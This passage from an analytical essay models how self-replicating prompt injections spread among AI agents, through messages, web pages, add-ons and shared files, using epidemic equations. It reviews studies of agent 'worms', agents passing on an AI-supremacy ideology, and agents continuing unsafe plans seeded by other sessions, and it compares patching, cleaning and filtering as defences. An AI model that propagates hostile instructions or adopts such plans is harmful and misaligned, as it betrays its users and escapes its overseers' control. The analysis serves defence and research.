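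Cleaned agents become susceptible again, so the model is SIS and infections level off at a plateau. To calculate it, the paper converts both processes to continuous rates. If owners clean a fraction g of infected agents per cycle, the plateau is

i = 1 − (−ln(1 − g))/ln(1 + a)

| Model | Step rate a | Cycles until half are infected, without cleaning | Plateau with 5% cleaned per cycle | Plateau with 50% cleaned per cycle | Cleaning that ends the outbreak |
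|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 97% | 58% | above 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 97% | 56% | above 80% |
| GLM-5, Nemotron-3-Super | 2.8 | 7.9 | 96% | 48% | above 74% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 95% | 37% | above 67% |

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its equations. Infections multiply by 1 + a in each cycle, and cleaning leaves a fraction 1 − g of them. The outbreak shrinks if (1 + a)·(1 − g) is below 1, or equivalently if g is above a/(1 + a).

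Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 50% scenario that cleaning alone cannot prevent an outbreak across the whole population, however often owners do it. Their model supports only the narrower claim that cleaning half of the infected agents per cycle is not enough when each agent has five peers. In another of the paper's curves, an outbreak dies out at that cleaning rate because each agent has only one peer.

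The conclusion is more plausible as a practical judgement. Cleaning four fifths of infected agents in every cycle might be possible if a cycle lasts a week and one company runs all the agents, but it would be very hard if a cycle lasts an hour and the agents belong to thousands of people. The projection gives time only in cycles, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

The threshold also depends on the success rate used to calculate it. It rises to between 73% and 83% with the rate at which agents passed the text on, and falls to between 52% and 76% with the success rate on first attempts.

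### What the projection assumes

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infecting a peer | 0.40 to 0.84 | Measured in isolated tests |
| Number of agents | 40,000 | Counted by the OpenClaw project, but the projection assumes that all are susceptible and run the same model |
| Peers contacted per cycle | 5 | Assumed |
| Choice of peers | Random | Assumed |
| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | 5% or 50% | Assumed |
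| Cleaned agents become susceptible again | Always | Assumed |

The step rate is the number of peers times the success rate, so both affect the result equally. Zhang and colleagues call five peers a conservative choice, but they have no data on how many peers OpenClaw agents contact. With two peers instead of five, the step rate for Kimi-K2.5 falls from 2.0 to 0.8, and the time until half the agents are infected rises from 9.6 to 18 cycles.

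The projection also assumes that each agent contacts five new peers in every cycle. An agent with five permanent contacts can't infect 21 to 32 different agents, however long it stays infected. Suppose every agent always talks to the same five others and these links are otherwise random. Each successful infection uses up one link to a susceptible agent and opens four more. If each link succeeds with probability q per cycle, the number of such links therefore multiplies by 1 − q + 4q, or 1 + 3q. For MiniMax-M2.5, that is 3.5 per cycle instead of 5.2, and for Kimi-K2.5 it is 2.2 instead of 3.0. If agents mostly talk within small teams, growth is even slower because their contacts overlap.

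Early growth could instead be faster if some agents have many more contacts than others. OpenClaw agents take part in group chats and post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An infected agent in a channel with a thousand others may expose all of them with one message, while an agent that talks only to its owner exposes none. An average of five contacts would not show this variation, which can lower the epidemic threshold as hubs do in other networks.

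Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to be slower than their tests suggest. Other messages would compete for an agent's attention, people might notice a suspicious request, and some owners would have changed the default settings. These reasons concern the chance that a contact succeeds, so they do not make up for the missing contact data.

### Why a short chain can belong to a large outbreak

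Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. Each infected agent tried to infect just one other agent, and the chain ended at the first failure. Chains averaged 4.8 hops by the add-on route, 4.1 by web page and 3.0 by direct message. The chance of continuing at each hop was 0.96, 0.86 and 0.74 respectively.

If that chance is p at every hop, a chain reaches hop n with probability p^n. This probability shrinks with every hop even when an outbreak is growing, because it covers only one path. R also depends on how many other agents each infected agent contacts. If each contacts c others, R is c·p, and the expected number of new infections at hop n is (c·p)^n. The table combines success rates from *AgentWorm* with invented contact numbers.

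| Chance per contact, p | Contacts per infected agent, c | One chain reaches hop 5 | R | Expected new infections at hop 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1 | 82% | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| 0.74 | 1 | 22% | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| 0.74 | 3 | 22% | 2.2 | 54 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 1% | 2.0 | 32 |

The outbreak with the most durable chain in the table dies out, while the one with the least durable chain doubles in each generation. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) states that spread tends to be exponential if each infected agent interacts with more than 1/p others, which means at least three for p = 0.40.

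In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, only 24% of chains with GPT-5.6 Luna and 44% with Kimi-K2.6 reached the fourth hop. But in larger simulations with 30 agents, each agent infected early went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model.

*Mind Viruses* shows another way to misread successful spread in a small group. Papadopoulos and colleagues put six coding agents in a team and infected one with an ideology it was meant to spread. In one version, the infected agent could message everyone, and in the other it could message only one teammate, who could then message the rest. Infection was much lower in the second version because the text often failed to get past the second hop. In the first version, many of the infections came directly from the initially infected agent (hop 1), so they are not evidence that the other agents infected each other.

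### Copying errors

When an agent rewrites the text, errors can build up with each hop. Zhang and colleagues saw this on the direct-message route, where the instructions gradually became vaguer and less forceful. The other two routes avoided this because each infected agent pointed its peers to the same stored web page or add-on. Those routes therefore depend on one source, and removing the page or add-on would stop new infections by that route, even though infected agents would keep recommending it.

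Copying errors that make the text less persuasive reduce both R and the chance that a chain survives. In an invented example, each infected agent contacts three others, the first hop succeeds with probability 0.8, and errors reduce that probability by a tenth at each later hop. These errors lower the chance that a single chain reaches hop 5 from 33% to 11%. R falls from 2.4 at the first hop to 0.93 at the tenth. New infections peak at about 60 at hop 9, compared with about 2,600 at the same hop if the copies were perfect.

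This decline happens even if nearly every agent is still susceptible and nobody has cleaned anything. As with Austria's first wave, someone who fitted a logistic curve to the counts would wrongly attribute the decline to running out of susceptible agents.

But copying errors do not always weaken an infection. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran chains of up to ten hops in which agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and kept only their saved files afterwards. Each hop had a fixed number of meetings, divided among the agents infected at the previous hop. In some chains, the original ideology faded while the infection rate held steady. The text had changed into a version that agents accepted more readily and kept passing on.

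R therefore falls only if the errors damage whatever makes agents accept the text and pass it on. A defender who searches only for the original wording could conclude that the outbreak is over while it is still growing.

In the same experiments, an ideology of AI supremacy spread among coding agents running DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited.

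### Unsafe plans without an attacker

An outbreak among agents can begin without an attacker if one agent comes up with an unsafe plan by itself and others follow it. In a September 2026 study, Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab separate this process into seeding, contact, adoption and recovery. They count sessions, each of which is one agent working on one task, rather than whole AI models.

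A seed is an unsafe plan that begins without outside influence. If a seed occurs with probability p at each decision, the chance of at least one in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. When p is one in 10,000, the chance is 63% after 10,000 decisions, and a seed is almost certain after 100,000. A company that runs many agents should therefore expect seeds even if each agent is very reliable.

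The other three processes determine how the plan spreads. Contact means another session reads material from an unsafe session, and adoption means it then follows the plan. Recovery includes both an agent correcting itself and someone stopping or resetting it. R0 is the number of sessions that an unsafe session exposes before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each adopts the plan. For a mixture of models, Wu and colleagues replace this product with a next-generation matrix.

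If R0 is below 1, each seed leads to an average of 1/(1 − R0) affected sessions, including itself, which is five sessions when R0 is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. With 100,000 decisions and one seed per 10,000, there are 10 seeds, so the expected totals are 50 and 200 affected sessions. Halving the seeding rate halves either total, while lowering R0 from 0.95 to 0.8 cuts the total by three quarters. If R0 is above 1, a single seed can start an outbreak that reaches a large share of all sessions.

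Wu and colleagues tested adoption with 20 scenarios, such as approving a software release or handling a medical message. They weakened the safeguards of the model Qwen and used it to write the beginning of each unsafe session. They then gave this history to another model as its own unfinished work and told it to continue. For comparison, they also gave the same model an ordinary version of the task and a direct request for the harmful act.

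In the four set-ups that gave the main results, the models took the harmful action in 0–5% of ordinary tasks and in 40–95% of cases after exposure to the unsafe history. They also took it 5 to 45 percentage points more often after exposure than when asked directly. A model that rarely starts an unsafe plan, and often refuses a request for one, may still continue a plan that appears to be under way.

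These percentages come from one run of each scenario, so they are rough. No harm occurred in the 20 ordinary tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as about 17%, and 20 tasks are far too few to estimate a seeding rate of one in 10,000. The exposure was also unusually strong, because the unsafe history appeared as the model's own past work. A message from another agent might have much less influence.

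The experiment measured one step from exposure to harmful action. It did not test whether the second agent would expose a third, and it gave no contact or recovery rates, so it cannot be used to estimate R0. Wu and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an autonomous cascade. They separately found that some test environments can exchange data, which shows that contact is possible but does not show how often agents make it.

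### Contagion or a common cause

Many agents may behave in the same unsafe way because of a common cause rather than contagion. For example, OpenAI's agents gathered on a message board during their July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, and either could explain why.

Both explanations can also apply within one system. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined 15 academic designs for AI trading systems. Fourteen read news, so a false story could mislead many agents at once. Ten passed free text between agents, which could let an injection spread from one agent to the next. Harm can also spread through the market without compromising any more agents.

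Investigators can test whether cases spread between agents or have a common cause by running the same tasks with communication between agents switched off. Contagion would stop, but a common cause would continue to produce cases at the same rate. For a past incident, they need records of what each agent read before its behaviour changed.

### OpenAI's finding and the evidence since

The self-replicating injections that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 came from GPT-Red, a model the company trains to attack its other models. OpenAI says GPT-Red pursues a goal by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. The company found the injections in June, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026).

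An internal model based on GPT-5.4-mini was vulnerable in the email and file tests, and GPT-5.5 was vulnerable in a test with the workplace chat service Slack. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. As Cross notes, the published examples show one agent copying the injection into its own output, not a chain of agents. They show that a model can become a source of infection, but they don't include the success rate per hop in a chain or an estimate of R.

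OpenAI now includes self-replication among the attacks it uses in training and expects later models to resist it better. Its published success rates for GPT-5.6 cover a broader class of attack, in which hostile instructions arrive through a web page, email, file or other tool. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the attempts in OpenAI's test environments succeeded 3.77% of the time against the Sol version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. If self-replicating injections succeeded at the same rates, each infected agent would have to expose about 27 to 34 others for R to reach 1.

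However, a success rate depends on the particular combination of model, attack and task, so it cannot be assumed to carry over from one forecast to another. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an injection reached 38% of assistants running Luna. That figure is not directly comparable with a success rate per exposure, because an assistant can encounter an infected file many times. But at 2.94% per exposure, infecting 38% of assistants would take about 16 exposures each. Either the assistants encountered the text very often, or the attack worked better than the average one in OpenAI's tests.

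The clearest demonstration in a product that people already use came in July 2026, when researcher Håkon Måløy made hidden instructions copy themselves between documents through Microsoft's Copilot for Word (Willison, 2026, *AI Worming through Word*). It was not an outbreak, and the instructions spread through documents rather than messages.

In a public challenge, about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded, Willison reports. The agent had explicit instructions not to reveal secrets, change its own files or run commands because of an email. If the attempts had been independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.06%. But many people probably tried similar tricks, and they were trying to extract a secret rather than make the agent spread a self-replicating message. The result still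 shows that the rates in *AgentWorm* do not apply to every OpenClaw agent.

None of these accounts documents a self-replicating injection spreading between agents in everyday use. OpenAI reported no sign of one in a real security incident. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise notes that Morris II showed such a worm was feasible but caused no outbreak on public email.

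A rumour circulated in September 2026 that AI models had left self-replicating prompts on public websites. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词，训练已被迫叫停* links it to a television remark by the American politician Andrew Yang, who was relaying what the head of an AI laboratory supposedly believed. The article presents OpenAI's disclosure as confirmation, but the disclosure was about copies made in simulated emails and files.

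## Prompt injections that spread through shared files

AI assistants can infect one another through files that people share in their ordinary work, such as the Word documents in Måløy's demonstration, even if the assistants never exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, has the best measurements of this kind of spread.

Each simulated user in the study has a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants cannot contact each other, and they act only when their users ask them to read, write or edit a file. Hostile text in one file can still reach many of them. An assistant reads the file and stores the text in memory. Days later, it puts the text into an unrelated file, which another user asks their own assistant to read.

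### Small groups and large ones

The researchers built 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people. Half were workplaces, such as a hospital office or a software team, and half were private settings, such as a household or friends planning a party. Each run lasted 10 to 20 time steps and began with one infected file. All assistants in a run used the same model, and the researchers ran every group twice with each of four models. The hostile text's goal ranged from a false preference for Coca-Cola to repeatedly running an attacker's software.

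| Model | Memory holds the goal | Can also pass it on | Runs in which anyone caught it | Chance of a further hop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 80% | 0.71 (0.63–0.77) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 78% | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 99% | 0.93 (0.90–0.97) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 100% | 0.98 (0.97–1.00) |

If "infected" means able to infect others, the range is 32% to 73% instead of 38% to 98%. Most of the study's other figures count any assistant whose memory holds the goal as infected. The choice of definition makes little difference in the larger groups, because the two counts never differed by more than two assistants.

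The last column is the chance that an outbreak reaches the next hop after reaching the one before. It describes the longest chain in a run, not the success rate per contact, so it can be below 1 even when R is above 1. For example, if the number of others each infected assistant infects follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.3, 27% infect nobody. An outbreak with one infected assistant then has a 0.73 chance of reaching another hop, close to the figure for Luna.

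The researchers also tuned the hostile text separately for each model. This took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for Luna, and they stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The rates therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve and are a poor guide to how a typical injection would perform. Harmful goals spread less well than harmless ones. When every goal would have damaged security, the infected share fell from 38% to 27% for Luna and from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

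Three larger groups had 30 assistants each, ran for up to 60 steps and began with three infected files. Each of the four models ran once in each group, for 12 runs in total. The infection reached 60–80% of assistants with Luna, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6 and 90–100% with the other two models. The longest chain of infection had eight hops.

### The attacker's server

All of these results depended on a server run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent their new files to it, and it returned each file with a complete copy of the hostile text, so copying errors could not build up from one hop to the next. An assistant still had to retain the goal and write it into the file.

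The researchers tested the attack without a server on only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The infection took hold in 38% of runs and reached a second hop in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. On average, 21% of assistants became able to pass it on. The closest comparison with a server is the 71% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the gap may partly reflect the difference between the two models.

Without the server, an outbreak that had already started had a 0.73 chance of reaching another hop, about the same as Luna's chance with the server. Most of the difference therefore came at the first hop. A determined attacker would probably achieve higher figures, because the researchers made only a modest effort to improve this version.

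Most copies of the injected text that survived in shared files were nearly intact, whereas on the direct-message route in *AgentWorm* the text grew vaguer as agents rewrote it. The attacker's main problem with shared files was that assistants left the text out altogether. Assistants that held it in memory omitted it from 32% of their files at the first hop and from about 65% at the next two, although the later figures are based on few files.

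### Files in the place of mosquitoes

Ross's malaria model can combine these measurements, with assistants as people and files as mosquitoes. The study does not use Ross's model, so this comparison is an interpretation of its data. Smith and colleagues describe the malaria cycle in four steps, three of which have a counterpart here.

| Malaria | Shared files | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| An infected mosquito bites a person, who catches the parasite | A clean assistant opens an infected file and adopts the goal | 18–55% of files opened by clean assistants were infected, and 69–100% of those converted the reader |
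| The parasite multiplies in the person | The text stays in the assistant's memory | Almost no loss over 15 steps |
| A clean mosquito bites an infected person and picks up the parasite | An infected assistant writes a file that contains the goal | 69% of files, pooled over the four models |
| The parasite develops inside the mosquito | None, because a new file is infectious at once | – |

The study concludes that encountering an infected file is the step that limits spread. This describes the results accurately, since assistants usually adopted the goal once they had opened such a file. But the share of files that are infected corresponds to v in Ross's equations, the infected fraction of mosquitoes, which starts near zero and rises with the outbreak. Clean assistants do much of their reading early, before many infected files exist, so a low average share of infected files among those they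 read is partly due to timing.

Following one infected assistant helps to find the cause. Let w be the share of its new files that carry the goal, c the chance that such a file converts a clean reader, and m the number of clean readers its files reach. Then R = m·w·c, which combines the two stages of transmission as Ross's model does.

| Model | w | c | w·c | Readers needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
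| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | about 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | about 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.2 |

With Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the injection most often fails to spread because an infected assistant leaves the goal out of the file it writes. With GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, infected assistants nearly always include the goal and readers nearly always pick it up, so the number of readers is the main limit. In the larger groups, each assistant's files reached an average of 3.6 different readers per run. If all those readers were uninfected and opened the file after its author was infected, R would be near 1 for Luna and near 3 for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

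Luna's conversion rate under this attack was 69% per infected file, whereas attacks on the same model rarely succeeded in OpenAI's own tests.

The analogy with malaria is weakest on memory. People recover from malaria, but 1,473 infected assistants showed no measurable loss of the injected goal over up to 15 steps. If the recovery rate is zero, Ross's threshold disappears, and any infection that can spread at all will eventually reach every assistant that keeps opening infected files and can be converted.

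Luna's outbreaks nevertheless levelled off, partly because some assistants kept resisting. One read six infected versions of files and never adopted the goal. If every read had an independent 69% chance of converting the reader, six reads in a row would fail less than one time in a thousand. The assistants ran the same model, so the difference must come from something else, such as what was already in their memory or the tasks they were doing.

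An infected file is more like a contaminated door handle than a mosquito, in that it does not seek out people. Doubling the number of files in a company does not double the number people ask their assistants to read. *Fomite-mediated transmission as a sufficient pathway* notes that norovirus and rhinovirus can spread through contaminated surfaces, and one surface can infect many people without moving.

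### Most assistants infected nobody

For files, homogeneous mixing means that any assistant is equally likely to read any other's files. The 12 larger runs provide a test of this assumption, because the researchers used the last suspect file each assistant had read before its infection to reconstruct which assistant had probably infected which.

| Model | R for assistants infected by step 15 | R for those infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion κ |
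|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| All models | 1.66 | – | 0.79 |

Each early value of R is based on only 19 to 30 assistants. One assistant in a Kimi-K2.6 run infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would be about 1.4. Transmission with Kimi-K2.6 was about as uneven as in SARS and COVID-19, for which the study cites dispersion values of roughly 0.1 to 0.6. Transmission with Luna wasn't uneven at all, and no assistant infected more than three others.

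Over all 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Chance could explain much of this unevenness, because the average infected assistant caused no more than 0.9 infections. Of the 318 infected assistants, 286 had not started with one of the original infected files, and each of those caught the infection from at most one other assistant. If transmissions had been spread among the infected assistants at random, about 41% would have infected nobody, and the top 20% would have caused about 53% of transmissions.

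The longest tail is much harder to attribute to chance. The three assistants that spread the injection most infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each had the files with the most readers in its run. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a single file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants. Directly or indirectly, that file caused 22 of the run's 30 infections.

The assumption of homogeneous mixing failed here because reading was uneven, although the assistants were similarly susceptible. Among assistants that had at least five tasks, the infection eventually reached 93% of those with many readers and 92% of those with few. An assistant's place in the network affected when it was infected and how many others it infected, but hardly changed its chance of eventually being infected.

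These results don't show how uneven file sharing is in a real company, because the networks were synthetic and built without pronounced hubs. Real offices where everyone opens the same few templates or reports could have more superspreading. In the 36 smaller groups, measures such as the number of contacts and the clustering coefficient had almost no correlation with the share infected. But those networks were all connected random graphs of similar density, so there was little difference in structure for such measures to capture.

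The early values of R also reflect the experiment's design. The schedule for the larger groups placed 65–80% of assistants within three hops of an original infected file and gave every assistant two to six separate files through which the infection could arrive. With the R and κ measured for Kimi-K2.6, outbreaks from three infected assistants would all die out by chance in roughly three in ten runs. The researchers designed the schedule to prevent this, and none of the 12 runs failed.

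### Why infections grew in a straight line

In the larger groups, the infection reached about one new assistant every two steps, or every two to three with Luna. According to the study, growth should be linear if spread is limited by how often assistants exchange files. But rare exchanges alone would only slow exponential growth, because twice as many infected assistants would still write twice as many infected files.

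Linear growth requires a cap on new infections per step, like the bandwidth limit on Slammer's scanning. The schedule may have imposed such a cap, because it had only about three tasks per step across all 30 assistants, and many of those did not involve an uninfected assistant reading a file.

The runs were also too small for exponential growth to show. With about 190 tasks shared among 30 assistants, each assistant gets roughly one task every nine or ten steps, which fits the median generation interval of 10 steps. If three assistants are infected at the start and R stays at 1.66, the next three generations contain about 5, 8 and 14 assistants, which brings the total to 30, the whole population. Exponential growth therefore has to slow down almost as soon as it begins.

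The table compares linear growth of one new infection every two steps with a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.09 per step. Both start with three infected assistants out of 30.

| Step | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 12.1 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 18.7 |
| 40 | 23.0 | 24.1 |
| 50 | 28.0 | 27.3 |

The two curves always differ by fewer than two assistants, and three runs per model are too few to distinguish them. At step 20, the three more susceptible models had infected 36–43% of assistants, or 11 to 13, which is consistent with both curves. The straight line is therefore not evidence that infections spread through files grow linearly in larger populations.

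The data also suggest that the task schedule mattered more than contagion. The step at which an assistant got its first task had a correlation of 0.96 with the step at which it became infected, and nearly every infected assistant caught the infection on its first task or soon afterwards. If the schedule added new assistants at a steady pace, infections would have risen steadily too, whatever the value of R.

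Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about COVID-19. Many countries' infection curves were close to straight lines for long periods, and Thurner, Klimek and Hanel (2020), in *A network-based explanation of why most COVID-19 infection curves are linear*, attributed this to the structure of contact networks. Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi (2021), in *Infection curves on small-world networks*, objected that such networks produce straight lines only when the infection is close to its epidemic threshold. Thurner, Klimek and Hanel (2021), in *Reply to Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi*, answered that they had described a change that occurs near R = 1 and had never claimed that it persists well below 1.

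The network explanation fits the assistants poorly because their R mostly did not stay near 1. In three of the four models, R fell from above 1.5 to below 0.7 within 30 steps, which looks much more like depletion. Luna is a possible exception, since its R fell only from 1.32 to 0.94.

A large organisation contains many groups of this size, and files sometimes pass between them. The total could grow exponentially even if the count within each group does not, as happened with Ebola in West Africa. Its growth rate would then depend on how often a file leaves the group that wrote it, which the study did not measure.

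### When memories are wiped but files remain

Wiping every assistant's memory sets the infected share of assistants to zero but leaves the infected files unchanged. In Ross's model, this is like curing every malaria patient on the same day but leaving the infected mosquitoes alive. New infections start as soon as those mosquitoes bite people.

Suppose that a company wipes the memories of 30 assistants when 40% of the files in circulation are infected. Each assistant then opens one file in the next ten steps, and 85% of infected files convert the reader. About ten assistants catch the infection again in those ten steps, more than three times as many as started the outbreaks in the larger groups. These numbers are invented, and the study did not try wiping memories during a run. But several of its runs show how long a file can remain a source of infection:

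- The DeepSeek-V4-Pro file that infected 14 assistants did so over 41 steps, long after its author had last worked on it.
- In a GPT-OSS-120B run, the infections descended from one original file stopped for 23 steps. Then five more assistants caught the infection from the same line.
- In another DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, the first assistant to open an original infected file resisted it. The file stayed in use and later converted three other assistants, which led to 25 of the run's 28 infections.

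Such delays are unusual. When an infected file converted a reader, it had been written a median of only three steps earlier. A team that saw no new infections for ten steps after a wipe could reasonably believe the outbreak was over, and an old file could then restart it.

Some animal diseases return in the same way. According to *Season of death, pathogen persistence and wildlife behaviour*, avian influenza breaks out in North America every two to four years when birds swallow virus that earlier outbreaks left in the environment. The agent that causes scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, can survive in the environment for at least 16 years. In the simulations in *The Role of Environmental Transmission in Recurrent Avian Influenza Epidemics*, birds caught influenza from the environment about a hundred times less often than from each other, yet those infections were critical to keeping the epidemic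 going. An archive could likewise keep a prompt injection spreading even if assistants seldom open it. Unlike a virus in lake water, a stored file does not decay, so it remains infectious until someone deletes it, cleans it or stops using it.

The effect of a wipe also depends on what it erases. The agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested read their saved files at the start of each session, so clearing only the conversation would not have cured them for even one session.

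## What ends the growth: patching, cleaning and cutting connections

In the simplest models, an outbreak peaks because infected hosts run out of susceptible ones. Software outbreaks often slow earlier, because people patch machines, clean them or disconnect them. Early infection counts can look the same in both cases.

Suppose two worms each start on eight machines and double every day. The first can infect only 10,000 machines, and nobody responds to it. The second can infect a million, but on day 7 a security team starts blocking its traffic, and from then on its transmission rate halves every two days. Nobody cleans any machines in either outbreak.

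| Day | Total infected, ended by depletion | Total infected, ended by response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 126 | 128 |
| 6 | 487 | 512 |
| 8 | 1,701 | 1,836 |
| 10 | 4,505 | 3,717 |
| 12 | 7,663 | 5,285 |
| 14 | 9,292 | 6,301 |
| 20 | 9,988 | 7,347 |

The totals differ by only 5% on day 6 and 8% on day 8. New infections peak on day 9 in the second outbreak and a little over a day later in the first. By day 14, about 700 machines are left to infect in the first outbreak, compared with more than 990,000 in the second. If the team removed its filters then, the second outbreak would start doubling daily again from 6,301 machines.

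Even a complete curve may not show why growth ended. If the growth rate falls over time as r/(1 + e^(r(t − T))), where T is the time when new infections peak, an outbreak in an unlimited population follows the logistic curve exactly. A scan for machines that are still vulnerable is much better evidence of the cause.

### Each response changes a parameter

In the SIR model, R = β·s/γ at any moment, so defenders can reduce R by lowering the transmission rate β, lowering the susceptible fraction s or raising the removal rate γ.

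| Response | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch hosts that are not yet infected | Lowers s | Protects only against the patched flaw |
| Clean infected hosts | Raises γ | Unpatched hosts can catch the infection again |
| Filter hostile traffic or text | Lowers β | Misses versions the filter does not recognise |
| Slow down each host's new contacts | Lowers β | Growth remains exponential if R stays above 1 |
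| Cut connections between groups | Lowers the number of contacts | The infection can still spread within a group |
| Delete infected files | Shortens the carriers' lifespan | One missed file can restart the outbreak |

Two responses that reduce R equally can slow an outbreak by different amounts. If the transmission rate β is 2 per day and the cleaning rate γ is 0.5 per day, R is 4 and infections double every 11 hours. Either halving β or doubling γ lowers R to 2. But halving β lengthens the doubling time to 33 hours, while doubling γ lengthens it to only 17 hours, because faster cleaning also shortens the generation interval.

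Unlike a speed limit, a limit on the total number of new addresses a machine can contact limits R directly. About one Code Red scan in 12,000 reached a vulnerable host. If each machine could have contacted at most 10,000 new addresses before someone inspected it, R would have been about 0.8. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) uses a branching process, which tracks how many infections each host causes, to design automatic containment that stops worms early.

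### How many hosts need protection

If a fraction f of hosts is immune and mixing is homogeneous, each infected host causes R0·(1 − f) new infections at the start. The outbreak cannot grow if

f > 1 − 1/R0

This threshold is 50% for R0 = 2 and 76% for R0 = 4.2, the highest per-cycle figure in *AgentWorm*'s projection. It is 95% to 97% for that paper's whole-infection figures of 21 to 32.

If protection is only partial, even more hosts need it. With R0 = 4.2, a filter that blocks 90% of attempts must cover 85% of hosts to stop the outbreak. A filter that blocks 70% cannot stop it even if every host has the filter, because R is still 1.26.

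If R falls only slightly below 1, many more infections can still follow. For example, 1,000 infected machines lead to about 9,000 more infections if R is 0.9, but only 1,000 more if R is 0.5.

Protecting hubs can take far fewer patches than protecting hosts at random. In the earlier network, where 5% of hosts were hubs and R0 was 7.6, defenders choosing hosts at random would have to protect 87% of them to stop the growth. If they protected only hubs, they would need to cover 88% of the hubs, or 4.4% of all hosts. This works only if defenders know which hosts are hubs in the network the infection spreads through, and if the remaining hosts have too few contacts to keep the infection going.

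### When the response grows with the outbreak

The SIR model removes only infected hosts and keeps the transmission rate constant. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, changed both assumptions, five years before their study of email worms. Owners also patch machines that the worm has not reached, and heavy scanning can overload routers and slow the worm down. They called the result the two-factor worm model. With y for the fraction of hosts patched before infection, it is

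ds/dt = −β·s·i − μ·s·(i + z)

di/dt = β·s·i − γ·i

dz/dt = γ·i

dy/dt = μ·s·(i + z)

β = β0·(1 − i)^η

The rate μ controls how quickly owners patch susceptible machines as more machines become infected and news of the worm spreads. The exponent η controls how strongly congestion slows transmission. If both are zero, the equations reduce to the SIR model.

For Code Red, Zou and colleagues set β0 = 0.8, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06 and η = 3, in arbitrary time units, which gives an R0 of 16. In the model's solution, infections peak when about 40% of hosts are infected, 18% have been infected and removed, 14% were patched before being infected and 28% are still susceptible. By then, congestion has cut β to 22% of its original value. With the same number of susceptible hosts but no congestion, R would be about 4.5, so the outbreak would still be growing.

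The logistic fit by Staniford and colleagues implied that Code Red had reached nearly every vulnerable server by about 19:00 UTC on 19 July 2001, but in the two-factor model it had reached roughly 60% of them by then.

The evidence for cleaning is fairly good. More than 150,000 of about 350,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before the worm's programmed stop at midnight UTC, and scans fell during the last several hours. The logistic model cannot produce that fall because it assumes that hosts stay infected. However, some of these machines had only been restarted and could be infected again.

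The evidence for congestion is weaker. Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to match the data, and compared the model's number of infected hosts with the number of addresses that attacked two monitored networks each hour. The two numbers are proportional only if each infected host scans at a constant rate, but in the model congestion cuts that rate by almost four fifths. Reports of overloaded routers support some slowdown but don't show how large it was.

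Pappu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) modelled Code Red data by adding a neural network to a differential equation in *Understanding Malware Propagation Dynamics through Scientific Machine Learning*. They report a 44% lower prediction error and interpret the learned terms as network saturation, security response and new variants. But their basic equation takes the observed counts as an input, and its fitted growth rate is 0.05 per day, compared with 1.8 per hour in the worm's first hours. Most of the rise in the model's output therefore comes from the input counts rather than from modelled contagion, so the fit is poor evidence of what slowed the worm.

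### How much time defenders have

If growth is exponential until defenders act, the number of infections at that moment is

seeds × 2^(delay / doubling time)

The table starts from ten infected hosts.

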